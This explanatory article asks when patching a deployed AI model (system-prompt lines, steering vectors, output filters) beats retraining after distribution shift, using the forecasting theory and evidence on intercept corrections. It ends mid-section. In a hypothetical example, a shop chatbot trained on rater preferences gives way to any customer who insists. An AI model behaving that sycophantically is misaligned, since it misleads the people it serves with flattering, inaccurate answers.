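# When behavioral patches to deployed AI models beat retraining after the world shifts

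## What is being compared when a patch is set against retraining?

A patch changes how a deployed AI model behaves without changing its trained weights, as retraining would. A company that runs a chatbot has to choose between the two when the chatbot starts to give wrong or unwelcome answers. Economic forecasters have faced much the same choice since at least the 1960s. When the economy shifted and their models kept missing in one direction, many of them added a constant to the forecast without changing the equations. Other economists looked down on this practice for decades, but some of them later worked out why it often helps. Their results may help in choosing between patching and retraining an AI model.

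### The parts of a deployed model that people can change

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units, and training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller sets of example answers and with rewards for good outputs. The developer then builds a usable system by combining the model with a chat window, web search, content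 checks and other parts. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with these other parts.

An imaginary shop sells coffee machines to households and runs a support chatbot. The chatbot is built on a language model that the shop did not train but pays an AI company to access. When a customer writes in, the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message together. The software turns this text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network transforms until the last layer produces a reply. Another program may check the reply before the customer sees it. Someone who wants different behavior can change the model's weights or apply a patch, which changes the instructions, the activations or the reply.

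The instructions sit in the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before anything the user writes. Anthropic's help page *System prompts* explains that the company's own Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors, and that the company revises it periodically. Those revisions do not reach businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface, so a shop like the invented one writes its own. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, it adds the sentence "Customers may return a machine within 14 days of delivery", and the chatbot receives the new rule from the next conversation on. The chatbot also receives other instructions, including the customer's demands. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that sets which instruction the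 company's models should follow when those from OpenAI, the developer and the user conflict.

A steering vector works further in. It is a fixed direction that engineers add to the network's activations while it runs, in order to push behavior one way. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the general recipe: pick a concept, find the direction that stands for it inside the network, and add that direction at chosen layers as the model writes. Suppose the shop starts to supply cafés, and the café owners find the chatbot's replies gushing. Engineers run a hundred brisk replies and a hundred gushing ones through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then compute

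v = (average activation for brisk replies) − (average activation for gushing replies)

and, in every later conversation, replace each activation a at that layer with a + c·v, where the number c sets how hard they push. The vector v stays the same whatever the customer has written. Adding it requires access to the inside of the network, so a shop that rents its model would normally need the provider's help.

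The third kind of patch, an output filter, is a separate check that blocks, replaces or reroutes what the model produces. The shop might send a human employee any draft reply that promises a refund of more than 200 euros. The model still writes the same drafts, but fewer of them reach customers.

Some patches involve training. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) borrows the word "patch" from software maintenance for a small add-on that a vendor sends to customers to repair a safety fault in a released model. The add-on is a short block of numbers that goes in front of the customer's text, and the vendor finds those numbers by training, with a safer model as the guide. The method still counts as a patch because the released model's own weights stay frozen. Retraining, which statisticians call refitting, changes those weights, and ranges from brief fine-tuning on new examples or new rewards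 to a complete repeat of the training process.

Ostermann and colleagues compare the weights to a landscape of possible behaviors. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering bends the path across it. Fine-tuning is therefore hard to reverse, whereas removing a patch brings back the old behavior. This is useful when a patch turns out badly, but it also means that a patch leaves any fault in the weights in place.

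### When the world moves

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that most pre-release tests of AI models take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Customers, products and rules change after testing ends. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

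Researchers sort these shifts with a little probability. Write X for the input, here the customer's message, and Y for the outcome that the model is supposed to get right. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' progress, starts from the joint distribution of the two, which factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

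Here P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome given the message, and P(X | Y) is the probability of each message given the outcome. The main forms of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), stays the same. This happens to the coffee-machine shop when it starts serving cafés. Café owners write tersely, in trade terms, about machines that run all day. The right answer to any given message hasn't changed, but the chatbot now gets many messages of a kind that was rare in its training, and it may handle them badly.

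Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the distribution of messages for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose customers report "no water comes through" in 80% of complaints caused by a failed pump and 40% of those caused by limescale. Normally, failed pumps cause 10% of complaints and limescale the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a "no water" message means a failed pump is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%, so advice to descale the machine is sensible. Then the factory ships a bad batch, and failed pumps come to cause half of all complaints. The chance that the same message means a failed pump rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or about 67%, so the descaling advice is now wrong about two times in three, even though customers describe each fault as they did before.

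Usage varies a little. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks cope with data that change over time, applies the name to any change in P(Y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the form prior probability shift and also requires P(X | Y) to stay fixed. The stricter definition is more useful because it specifies what has not changed, which a correction has to rely on.

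Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relationship between input and output, so that the same input calls for a different output. Under the new return period, for example, a customer who writes "I got it three weeks ago and want to send it back" should be told no, though the correct answer last month was yes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is exactly what such a model is built to estimate.

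Real events usually take more than one form. A shop that takes on cafés as customers will probably also see different faults and write a different warranty. The scheme also assumes that each input has a right output that someone could write down. That is true of a return period but much less true of a good tone of voice, so the three names are a rough guide for language models.

A language model faces shift simply because time passes. Anthropic notes that Claude's training data are fixed, so the model doesn't automatically know about events after its cutoff, such as election results. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a patch for this problem in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. The Opus 4.6 prompt included a line stating that Donald Trump was the current president and giving the date of his inauguration, because the model would otherwise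 deny that he was president. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, a newly trained model whose data ran to January 2026, which made the patch unnecessary. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a similar notice telling Claude Opus 5 about export controls that had briefly taken two other Claude models out of service. It included a warning that things might have changed since and an instruction to check for newer information where the model could search.

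### When the model was wrong all along

Misspecification is a mismatch between a model's form or training objective and the process or goal it is meant to capture. It doesn't require any change in the world. Suppose the people who rated answers during the chatbot's post-training tended to prefer agreeable ones, so the model gives way to any customer who insists. It did this on its first day at the shop and would keep doing it even if the world never changed.

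Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, separate the two problems sharply for statistical models. Suppose the shop's manager forecasts the weekly number of support messages from past sales and leaves out the weather, which raises the number in some weeks and lowers it in others. So long as the model has a constant term and nothing fundamental changes, these effects average out. The forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but they are right on average and no worse than the model's past fit led the manager to expect. Now suppose the model captures every cause at work so far, but a rival shop closes for good and the average rises from 1,000 messages a week to 1,300. The forecasts will then be about 300 too low every week until somebody changes the constant. Economists call a lasting change of this sort a structural break, and a location shift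 when it moves the average level of what they are forecasting.

So a model can be wrong in a stable world without causing unexpected failures, and a model that was right can become wrong when the world changes. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear after the break. A model that matched the process at every moment, including afterwards, would never fail, so in that sense a failed forecast always involves a misspecified model. The two cases differ in whether the mismatch came from a change in the world or was there from the start.

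The second possibility is realistic for language models. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the behavior it intends. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways once the situation changes. Only a shift reveals this last kind of fault. Suppose the shop's chatbot has learned to treat long, polite complaints as honest, a rule that happens to work for households. When the café owners arrive with their two-line messages, the chatbot rejects good claims because of a rule that was already wrong before the customers changed.

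Willison's comparison of the two Claude prompts contains a milder example, in the same document as the line about the president. The older prompt told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which were a verbal habit. Anthropic removed the instruction with the next model, and Willison supposes this was because that model no longer had the habit. Both lines were patches of a sentence or two in a system prompt, but the line about the president supplied a fact that had changed since training, while the instruction about words suppressed a habit that came from training.

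### The forecaster's constant

The forecasters' version of a patch is the intercept correction, a constant that they add to a model's forecast. The constant is commonly the model's latest error or an average of its recent errors, as Clements and Hendry (1996) describe in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. If last week's forecast was 290 messages too low, the shop's manager adds 290 to the next one and leaves the model alone. This removes most of the bias that the rival's closure caused, but it makes the forecasts noisier because last week's error also includes random variation. The economist Lawrence Klein wrote in 1971 of using "add factors", and other modellers spoke of putting forecasts "back on track". Less sympathetic colleagues said "ad hoc factors" or even "con adjustments", according to Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast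 Errors*. *A theory of intercept corrections* (Clements and Hendry, 2009) observes that such adjustments were routine, and that published forecasts from large economic models reflect, to varying degrees, both the model and its owners' adjustments.

David Hendry, who later built much of the theory, first objected to add factors at a meeting at the US Federal Reserve, asking a forecaster who used them why anyone would need them if the model was good. Advising a UK parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991 changed Hendry's mind. Even a good model can need a correction, because the world can change after the model is finished. But the objection was partly right, because adding the same constant also makes a bad model look better than it is.

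The two situations can look identical in the shop's transcripts, with the chatbot promising refunds that the shop does not owe. If the cause is the new return period, a sentence in the system prompt supplies the missing fact, and nothing else needs repair. If the cause is that the chatbot gives way to anyone who insists, the same sentence may well reduce the refunds, but the model will still give way about warranties, delivery dates and whether it is safe to open the machine while it is plugged in. When is a patch a reasoned protection against shift, and when does it only hide that the model is wrong?

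Economists can state that question exactly because a forecast is a number, the outcome arrives a few weeks or months later, and the difference between them is an error that anyone can add back. A chatbot's reply has no such numerical error. Adding a sentence to a system prompt is also unlike adding 290 to a sum, because the whole network processes the sentence along with everything else, and nobody can calculate the result beforehand. The comparison between the two fields is an analogy that may hold for some patches and fail for others.

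## Why can a corrected forecast beat a better model after a break?

Every forecasting model contains an explicit or implicit estimate of the average level of what it forecasts, based on past data. Adding the latest error to the next forecast brings that estimate up to date, but also adds one period's random noise. The correction therefore helps when the level has moved far compared with the noise, and does harm when the move is small or when something other than the level has changed.

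### Why a wrong model need not fail

Castle and colleagues, in their 2016 overview, start from an outcome y that depends on a number of inputs z:

y = θ + β₁(z₁ − κ₁) + β₂(z₂ − κ₂) + … + ε

Each κ is the mean of its input, so every bracket averages zero. The noise ε also averages zero, so θ is the mean of y. If the forecaster leaves out some inputs, the missing terms average zero and the estimated constant still equals θ on average. This is why the coffee-machine shop's forecasts stayed right on average even though they left out the weather.

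The missing terms make the model's errors larger both in its forecasts and in the data the manager used to fit it. Suppose ordinary noise in the weekly message count has a standard deviation of 150, and the weather adds 80 messages in half the weeks and removes 80 in the rest. The model's errors then have a standard deviation of 170 messages, both in the past and in the forecasts. Economists use the term "forecast failure" only when forecasts become much worse than the past fit led people to expect, so it does not apply to this model.

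Leaving an input out can improve the forecasts if its true effect is close to zero and the data give only a rough estimate of it. The general result has exceptions. A model with no constant term gives biased forecasts whenever θ is not zero. If errors come in runs, the usual formulas can make the model's stated margin of error too narrow, so that ordinary misses look like failure.

A location shift moves the mean of the variable being forecast from θ to θ*. Forecast errors then average θ* − θ, even if the forecaster had found every input and coefficient. If only the slopes β change, the errors get larger but still average zero. Castle and colleagues extend the zero average to changes in the inputs' means κ, but this holds only if the forecaster measures the inputs from their new means. Otherwise, each forecast includes β times the change in κ.

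A fuller list of what can go wrong comes from Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, who sort forecast errors by seven sources. Three of them readily produce errors with a non-zero average:

- a shift in the level after the forecaster has built the model
- a level that the model had wrong from the start, for instance because of an earlier shift that nobody noticed
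- a mistake in the latest data

Changed slopes, badly chosen inputs, imprecise estimates and noise mostly widen the spread of the errors instead. The most damaging breaks are also the easiest to detect afterwards, because they leave a run of errors with the same sign.

### Models that return to the old average

One might expect a model that takes in new data every week to catch up by itself. Most economic models do use the latest observation, but in a way that prevents this. A simple version is

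next week = μ + ρ × (this week − μ) + noise

where μ is the long-run mean and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. After an unusually busy week the forecast is for a fairly busy one, and further ahead the forecasts settle back to μ. Models of this kind are called equilibrium-correcting. The older name was "error-correcting", and Clements and Hendry explain in their 1996 paper why they dropped it: once the equilibrium has moved, the mechanism corrects towards the wrong place.

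Suppose the shop's model has μ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, and a rival's closure has raised the true average to 1,300. After a week with 1,300 messages, the model forecasts 1,150 for the next week, which is 150 too low on average. The following week's forecast uses the new observation, but it is again 150 too low on average because the formula still pulls it halfway back to μ. The error grows for longer forecasts, since the model predicts 1,075 two weeks ahead and 1,000 far enough ahead, which misses the whole shift.

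Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, notes that such forecasts tend to move opposite to the data. While messages are climbing to their new level, the model predicts a return to the old one. Hendry illustrates the size of the errors with values from a model of British money demand. The model closes a tenth of any gap each quarter, the equilibrium moves by 0.5 (about half of the money stock), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.015. In every quarter after the break, forecasts of the next quarter's growth then miss by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, more than three standard deviations. Forecasts of the level far ahead miss by the full 0.5, or 33 standard deviations.

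### The arithmetic of adding back an error

The trade-off is easiest to see when ρ is zero, because the outcome is then a mean plus noise. The outcome is μ + ε before the break and μ + d + ε afterwards, where d is the size of the shift. The noise ε has variance s² and is independent across periods. The model still forecasts μ after the break, so its latest error is d + ε₁, where ε₁ is the noise in that period. The next outcome will be μ + d + ε₂, where ε₂ is the next period's noise.

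Without a correction the next error is d + ε₂. Squaring it and averaging gives

mean squared error = d² + s²

because the cross term, 2dε₂, averages zero. If the forecaster adds the whole of the last error, the forecast becomes μ + d + ε₁ and the next error is ε₂ − ε₁. The shift has disappeared, but the forecast now contains the old noise as well:

mean squared error = 2s²

Adding the last error therefore pays when d² is greater than s², that is, when the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the noise in either direction. The forecaster can do better by averaging several errors. With k errors, all from after the break, the noise in the average has variance s²/k, so

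mean squared error = s²(1 + 1/k)

and the shift only has to satisfy d² > s²/k. With four errors, half a standard deviation is enough to break even.

A forecaster who has only one post-break error can add just a fraction c of it. The next error is then (1 − c)d + ε₂ − cε₁, with

mean squared error = (1 − c)²d² + (1 + c²)s²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives −2(1 − c)d² + 2cs² = 0, so the best fraction is

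c = d²/(d² + s²)

This approaches 1 as the shift grows and 0 as it shrinks. The table shows the formulas' values for shifts of two standard deviations and half a standard deviation, with s² = 1.

| Correction | Mean squared error, d = 2 | Mean squared error, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| Whole of the last error | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half of the last error | 2.25 | 1.31 |
| Best fraction of the last error | 1.80 (c = 0.8) | 1.20 (c = 0.2) |
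| Average of four errors, all after the break | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of four errors, one after the break | 3.50 | 1.39 |

The shop's noise is 150 messages, so the rival's closure, which added 300 a week, corresponds to d = 2. Adding the last error to the forecast cuts the typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) from 335 messages to 212. For a shift of only 75 messages, the same correction raises the typical miss from 168 to 212.

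The best fraction depends on d, which the forecaster doesn't know. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, estimate the fraction from past errors. They multiply each error by the one before it, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared errors. After a lasting shift, the products average d² and the squares average d² + s², so with enough post-break data the ratio approaches the value given by the formula above. When the history is short, they suggest starting with one half. In this example, correcting by half the last error beats both no correction and full correction for any shift between about 0.6 and 1.7 standard deviations, so it is a fair choice for a forecaster who suspects a shift but doesn't know its size.

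That ratio, r, also gives a more general break-even rule. If the uncorrected mean squared error is M and the errors keep the same average size, adding all of the last error to the next forecast gives a mean squared error of 2(1 − r)M, and adding the best fraction of it, which is r, gives (1 − r²)M. The full correction therefore helps only if r is above one half. For a location shift, this is the same condition as d² > s².

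The rule does not require a break, however. If a model omits an input that changes slowly, its errors also resemble one another from week to week, so r may be high even in a stable world. Clements and Hendry treat the last error as evidence that the mean has moved, whereas Liu and Vasnev use only the similarity between successive errors. An improvement in the forecasts after correction therefore does not show whether the mean has moved.

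A correction can also go out of date. Liu and Vasnev simulated pairs of forecasts whose errors were strongly persistent in the first half and much less persistent in the second. After the change, adding half the last error to the average of the two forecasts made its mean squared error 11% higher than with no correction. Adding a fraction estimated from the whole history made it 21% higher, since much of that history came from before the change.

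### How soon, and for how long

Averaging reduces noise, but an average may reach back past the break. If m of the k errors come from after it, the average contains only m/k of the shift, and

mean squared error = (1 − m/k)²d² + s²(1 + 1/k)

If the correction averages the last four errors and only one is post-break, three quarters of the shift remains. For d = 2, the mean squared error is then 3.5, which is better than the uncorrected forecast's 5 but much worse than the 2 from correcting with the last error alone. The four-error average improves to 2.25, 1.5 and 1.25 as the second, third and fourth post-break errors arrive, so it beats the last error once it includes three of them. For d = 0.5, averaging pre- and post-break errors is slightly worse than making no correction.

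Refitting has the same problem. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, bounds the excess error of a model fitted to a window of recent data. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared size of the break times the same factor, (1 − post-break share)², and the second is a learning term that shrinks as the window grows. If the window contains only post-break data, the first term is zero, so the longest such window gives the lowest bound.

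In the first period of the shift, there is no post-break error to use. Adding the previous error only adds noise, which raises the mean squared error from d² + s² for the plain model to d² + 2s². No form of intercept correction avoids this. *postshock* (Wang and Eck, 2026) describes an alternative for shocks known in advance. The forecaster estimates the effects of similar past shocks and adds a weighted average of them to the forecast. If the shop learned that another rival was about to close, its manager could look at how earlier closures affected shops in other towns. The average would rarely match the new effect exactly, but under some conditions adding it lowers the expected error.

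A shift may also end. Suppose the forecaster adds the last error every week, and the level moves by d for n weeks before going back. The correction misses the move at the start, then misses it again in the first week after the end, when it adds a d that no longer applies. Over those n + 1 weeks it comes out ahead only if

(n − 2)d² > (n + 1)s²

so a shift that lasts one or two weeks can never repay it. For d = 2 and s² = 1 a three-week shift gives a tie, and the correction wins from four weeks on.

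Castle and colleagues describe all such methods as insurance. The methods add variance to the forecasts in every quiet period, and whether the protection is worth it depends on how often and how far the level shifts. They also warn that a correction can make forecasts worse if the process already switches back and forth between levels and the model allows for this.

### When the slope moves instead

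Now leave the mean alone and change how the outcome responds to an input. Let x be the week's value of some input, measured from its mean, with variance q² and no connection from one week to the next. The forecaster's model has the old slope, and the true slope has changed by b. This week's error is bx₁ + ε₁ and next week's will be bx₂ + ε₂. Both average zero, and each has mean squared error b²q² + s². If the forecaster adds the first to the forecast, the next error becomes

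(bx₂ + ε₂) − (bx₁ + ε₁)

and since the two parts are independent, their variances add up:

mean squared error = 2(b²q² + s²)

The correction doubles the mean squared error. For example, if b²q² = 4 and s² = 1, the uncorrected mean squared error is 5, the same as for the location shift with d = 2. Adding the last error reduced the mean squared error to 2 for the location shift, but raises it to 10 here. Adding the average of the last k errors does less harm, but still multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + 1/k. The best fraction of the last error to add is zero, because an error caused by this week's input carries no information about next week's error.

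This result depends on both assumptions about the input. If x is persistent, so that a high week tends to follow a high week, successive errors resemble one another. With these numbers, the full correction improves the forecast only when the correlation between one week's x and the next exceeds 0.625.

The assumption of a zero mean matters more in practice. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, stress that a change in slope can itself move the mean. Suppose the shop receives 400 messages a week plus 3 for every machine it sells, and sells 200 machines in an average week, which makes 1,000 messages. A new, more troublesome machine raises the 3 to 4. The average rises to 1,200, so the change in slope causes a location shift of 200. Adding the last error to the forecast removes the part of the mean squared error that comes from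 this shift, which all weeks share, but doubles the rest. The correction reduces the mean squared error from 63,400 to 46,800 if weekly sales have a standard deviation of 30, but raises it from 85,000 to 90,000 if the standard deviation is 150.

The paper concentrates on changes in ρ, the weight on the previous observation. In an equation with intercept 500 and ρ = 0.5, the long-run mean is 500/(1 − 0.5) = 1,000. If ρ rises to 0.6 with the same intercept, the mean becomes 1,250. The paper shows that adding a step to the model at the date of the break may describe the new level well but still forecast badly, because the estimate of ρ mixes the two periods. The paper's remedy is to let ρ differ before and after the break as well, which requires refitting the model.

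### Correcting a forecast several steps ahead

Forecasters often need more than the next period's figure. They usually get it by feeding each forecast back into the equation to produce the next one, so a correction at one step affects later steps too. Clements and Hendry's 1996 paper compares four ways of applying it. Write the equation as

next week = a + ρ × (this week) + noise

and suppose the intercept a has risen by δ before the forecaster begins. The last error is then δ plus noise. Over h steps the uncorrected forecast accumulates a bias of Aδ, where A = 1 + ρ + … + ρʰ⁻¹.

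The most common scheme adds the last error at every step. These additions accumulate in the same way as the shift, which removes the bias, but the noise in that one error also accumulates and adds A²s² to the variance. A second scheme adjusts only the first step and lets the effect die away. At step h, this removes only ρʰ⁻¹δ of the bias but adds almost no variance. A third scheme leaves the intermediate steps alone and adds the error once, to the final forecast, which removes δ from the bias and adds s² to the variance. A fourth scheme fades the correction, for example by halving it at each step.

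The table gives the results four steps ahead for ρ = 0.5 and s² = 1. The last row uses a correction that halves at each step.

| Scheme | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error, δ = 2 | Mean squared error, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.875δ | 1.33 | 15.39 | 2.21 |
| Every step | 0 | 4.84 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| First step only | 1.75δ | 1.34 | 13.59 | 2.11 |
| Final step only | 0.875δ | 2.33 | 5.39 | 2.52 |
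| Fading | 1.375δ | 1.58 | 9.14 | 2.05 |

For the large shift the constant correction is best, and it must be best for any shift that is large enough, since every other scheme leaves a bias that grows with δ. For the small shift it is the worst of the five by a wide margin, and the fading correction comes first. If there has been no shift at all, the variance column is the whole mean squared error, and the constant correction has more than tripled it. (Clements and Hendry's text states that correcting only the final step leaves a larger bias than correcting only the first. Their own formulas give the opposite when ρ lies between 0 and 1, as the table shows.)

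Even the constant correction is unbiased only if the break changed only the intercept. If the break also raised the weekly growth in the shop's messages, the last error reflects only the growth so far, and the corrected forecast falls further behind with every step. Wang and Eck cite later work by Guillaume Chevillon, which found that the ranking of such strategies also depends on sample size and when the shift happened.

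### The same correction under another name

Some forecasters respond to breaks by differencing, which means modeling the change from one period to the next instead of the level. Differencing a model they have already estimated gives the same forecast as adding the model's last error to its next forecast.

Take the shop's equation again, with a = 500 and ρ = 0.5, and suppose that the last two weeks brought 1,280 and then 1,310 messages. For the second of those weeks the model gave 500 + 640 = 1,140, an error of 170. Its forecast for the coming week is 500 + 655 = 1,155, and adding the error makes 1,325. To difference the equation, the manager subtracts last week's version from this week's. The intercept cancels, leaving

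next change = ρ × (last change)

The last change was 30, so the next should be 15, and 1,310 + 15 is again 1,325. In symbols, with y₁ and y₂ for the two observations, the corrected forecast is

a + ρy₂ + (y₂ − a − ρy₁) = y₂ + ρ(y₂ − y₁)

and a has dropped out. The agreement continues further ahead, where the differenced equation reproduces the correction that a forecaster adds at every step. Hendry notes one remaining difference. The noise term in the differenced equation is the change in the original noise, with twice its variance, so the two are not the same as statistical models even though the forecasts match.

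A corrected model can therefore keep most of its value after a break. The correction replaces the old estimate of the level with recent observations but keeps ρ and any other slopes. A cruder rule drops those too and forecasts that the next change will equal the last one. In Hendry's money example, the uncorrected model has about six times the mean squared error of this rule, which uses no economics. Clements and Hendry explain in their 2010 paper that the latest change comes from the economy itself, so it already includes every shift and influence that the forecaster has overlooked. They add that such a rule doesn't really forecast, since it follows events closely after they have happened. Hendry's algebra shows that the differenced model has lower bias and variance than this rule after a shift in the equilibrium.

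The crude rule can beat an uncorrected model even when nothing has shifted. In another of Hendry's examples, this happens when the model omits a variable whose correlation from one period to the next is above 0.75 and whose random shocks each period have the same variance as the noise. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, likewise notes that several of these transformations reduce to naive rules that are often hard to beat.

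A forecaster can use more than the last observation without using the whole past. Castle and colleagues give a family of rules that replace the old growth rate and the old equilibrium with averages over recent periods. Averaging over a single period gives the differenced model, while averaging over the entire sample gives a model close to the original, with a similar bias after a shift.

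## How much have such corrections helped in real forecasts?

Corrections have made some real forecasts much more accurate and others clearly worse. When British growth collapsed in 2008, adding the last error to the next forecast cut the typical miss of four models by 25 to 55%. Over roughly the same years, the same correction raised the typical miss for British unemployment by 22 to 43%, because the unemployment models had not gone wrong. The gains usually shrink as forecasts look further ahead, and some of the best published results depend on errors that forecasters would not have known in time.

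Nearly all of this evidence comes from applying fixed rules to past data. Professional forecasters also use judgement to adjust their forecasts, which is harder to test. Clements and Hendry noted in 1996 that earlier British studies of modelling teams' own adjustments typically covered fewer than three forecasts.

### One recession, two results

In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues tested corrections on two British series through the recession that began in 2008. For gross domestic product (GDP), they fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. The simplest model, an autoregression, predicts growth from its own past values. Its 14 forecasts were too high by an average of 1.13 percentage points. Adding the previous quarter's error to each forecast reduced that bias to 0.10 points and the root mean squared error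 from 1.646 to 0.980.

The six unemployment forecasts, for 2009 to 2014, used annual data from 1865 to 2008. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. A vector autoregression forecasts several series together, each from the past values of all of them.

| Series and model | No correction | Last error added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, autoregression | 1.646 | 0.980 | −40% |
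| The same, with past breaks modelled | 1.382 | 1.033 | −25% |
| GDP growth, vector autoregression | 2.035 | 1.144 | −44% |
| The same, with past breaks modelled | 2.624 | 1.191 | −55% |
| Unemployment, vector autoregression | 0.901 | 1.101 | +22% |
| The same, with past breaks modelled | 0.790 | 1.129 | +43% |
| Unemployment, equilibrium-correcting model | 1.078 | 1.366 | +27% |
| The same, with past breaks modelled | 0.932 | 1.292 | +39% |

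The unemployment results roughly match the arithmetic. If errors average zero and are independent, adding the last error to the next forecast doubles the mean squared error, which raises its square root by 41%. Six forecasts are very few, so the paper also covers 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the level of unemployment did shift. In both periods the best methods were corrected models or simple rules that follow the latest data.

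The GDP results are better than the arithmetic for a single shift implies. The correction made the autoregression's errors less scattered as well as less biased, reducing their standard deviation from 1.20 to 0.97. That happens only when successive errors are correlated even after their average is subtracted. The correction was probably tracking a level that kept changing during the recession.

The old model was still worth keeping. Repeating the latest growth rate would also have produced almost no bias (0.11 points), but its root mean squared error would have been 1.614, against 0.980 for the corrected autoregression. A rule based on four-quarter averages had an error of 1.802, which was worse than the uncorrected autoregression.

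The unemployment models kept working through a recession in which GDP fell by 6% because they related unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and real growth, and interest rates fell sharply too. Unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. When Castle and colleagues tried a model based on GDP growth alone, it predicted a large rise that did not happen. The same six years therefore contained a damaging shift for one model but not for the other, so a forecaster looking only at the economy could not have decided whether to correct a model.

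The GDP figures are based on a single release of the data, from July 2011, so each "last error" includes revisions that nobody had at the time. Forecasters in 2008 would have had to correct their forecasts with rougher numbers.

### Forecasts further ahead

A correction that improves a forecast for next quarter can make forecasts worse when carried forward for three years. Clements and Hendry showed this with a model of British earnings, prices and unemployment. They fitted it to data up to the end of 1979 and never refitted it, then forecast up to 12 quarters ahead from every quarter until the data ended in early 1993. This gave 53 forecasts for one quarter ahead and 42 for twelve. The recession of 1979–81 and the Thatcher government's policies may have altered the long-run relationship that the model assumed between the three series. Its forecasts of earnings were persistently too high.

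The next table shows the results for earnings as approximate percentages. The typical miss combines the average miss with the reported standard deviation. Both corrections add the same constant at every step.

| Quarters ahead | Average miss: none | Last error | Mean of four errors | Typical miss: none | Last error | Mean of four errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
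| 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

Adding the last error reduces the average miss at every horizon. At 12 quarters it cuts the average miss by almost two thirds, but the accumulated noise raises the typical miss by 31%. Adding the average of four errors reduces the average miss slightly less but avoids much of the noise. It gives the smallest typical miss at every horizon in the table, although at 12 quarters that miss is only 7% smaller than with no correction.

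Corrections helped most with earnings. The price and unemployment equations in the same model faced the same upheaval, but each needed a different treatment. The price forecasts had hardly any bias four quarters ahead, so there was less to correct. At 12 quarters, the typical miss for prices was 7.4% without a correction, 10.6% with the four-error average and 15.2% with the last error. Corrections did even worse for unemployment. That equation forecasts changes, so a constant added every quarter accumulates without limit, and the squared errors grew very large until the correction was allowed to fade.

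Chevillon (2008), in *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts*, tested a different kind of correction on a wider set of data, with 22 series covering inflation, industrial production, GDP and short-term interest rates in six large economies from 1959 to 1999. The forecasts were for 2, 5, 10 and 20 quarters ahead and came from simple autoregressions refitted on the latest 40 quarters. Some used the usual step-by-step method, and others were "direct" forecasts, which used a separate equation linking today's value to the value several quarters later.

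The correction was the model's latest error at the same forecast horizon. For a forecast five quarters ahead, this is today's value minus the model's prediction of it from five quarters ago. If all five quarters came after the break, that error already includes the shift's full five-quarter effect, so the forecaster adds it once instead of accumulating it each quarter. If the break is more recent, the error includes only part of the effect.

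A corrected forecast came first in 71 of the 88 combinations of series and horizon. Uncorrected direct forecasts won 13, and the ordinary uncorrected method won 4. All four of its wins were for German interest rates, whose estimated break was on average seven quarters old, the most recent of any series. Chevillon concludes that the ordinary method does well only when the break is very recent. The evidence for that exception is thin, because when Chevillon groups all the forecasts by time since the break, the ordinary method does not win in any group, even for breaks within the last five quarters. The rankings also rest on averages of error ratios, some of them implausibly large, so they are a better guide to which method won than to how much it gained.

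### How much of the error to add, and when it arrives

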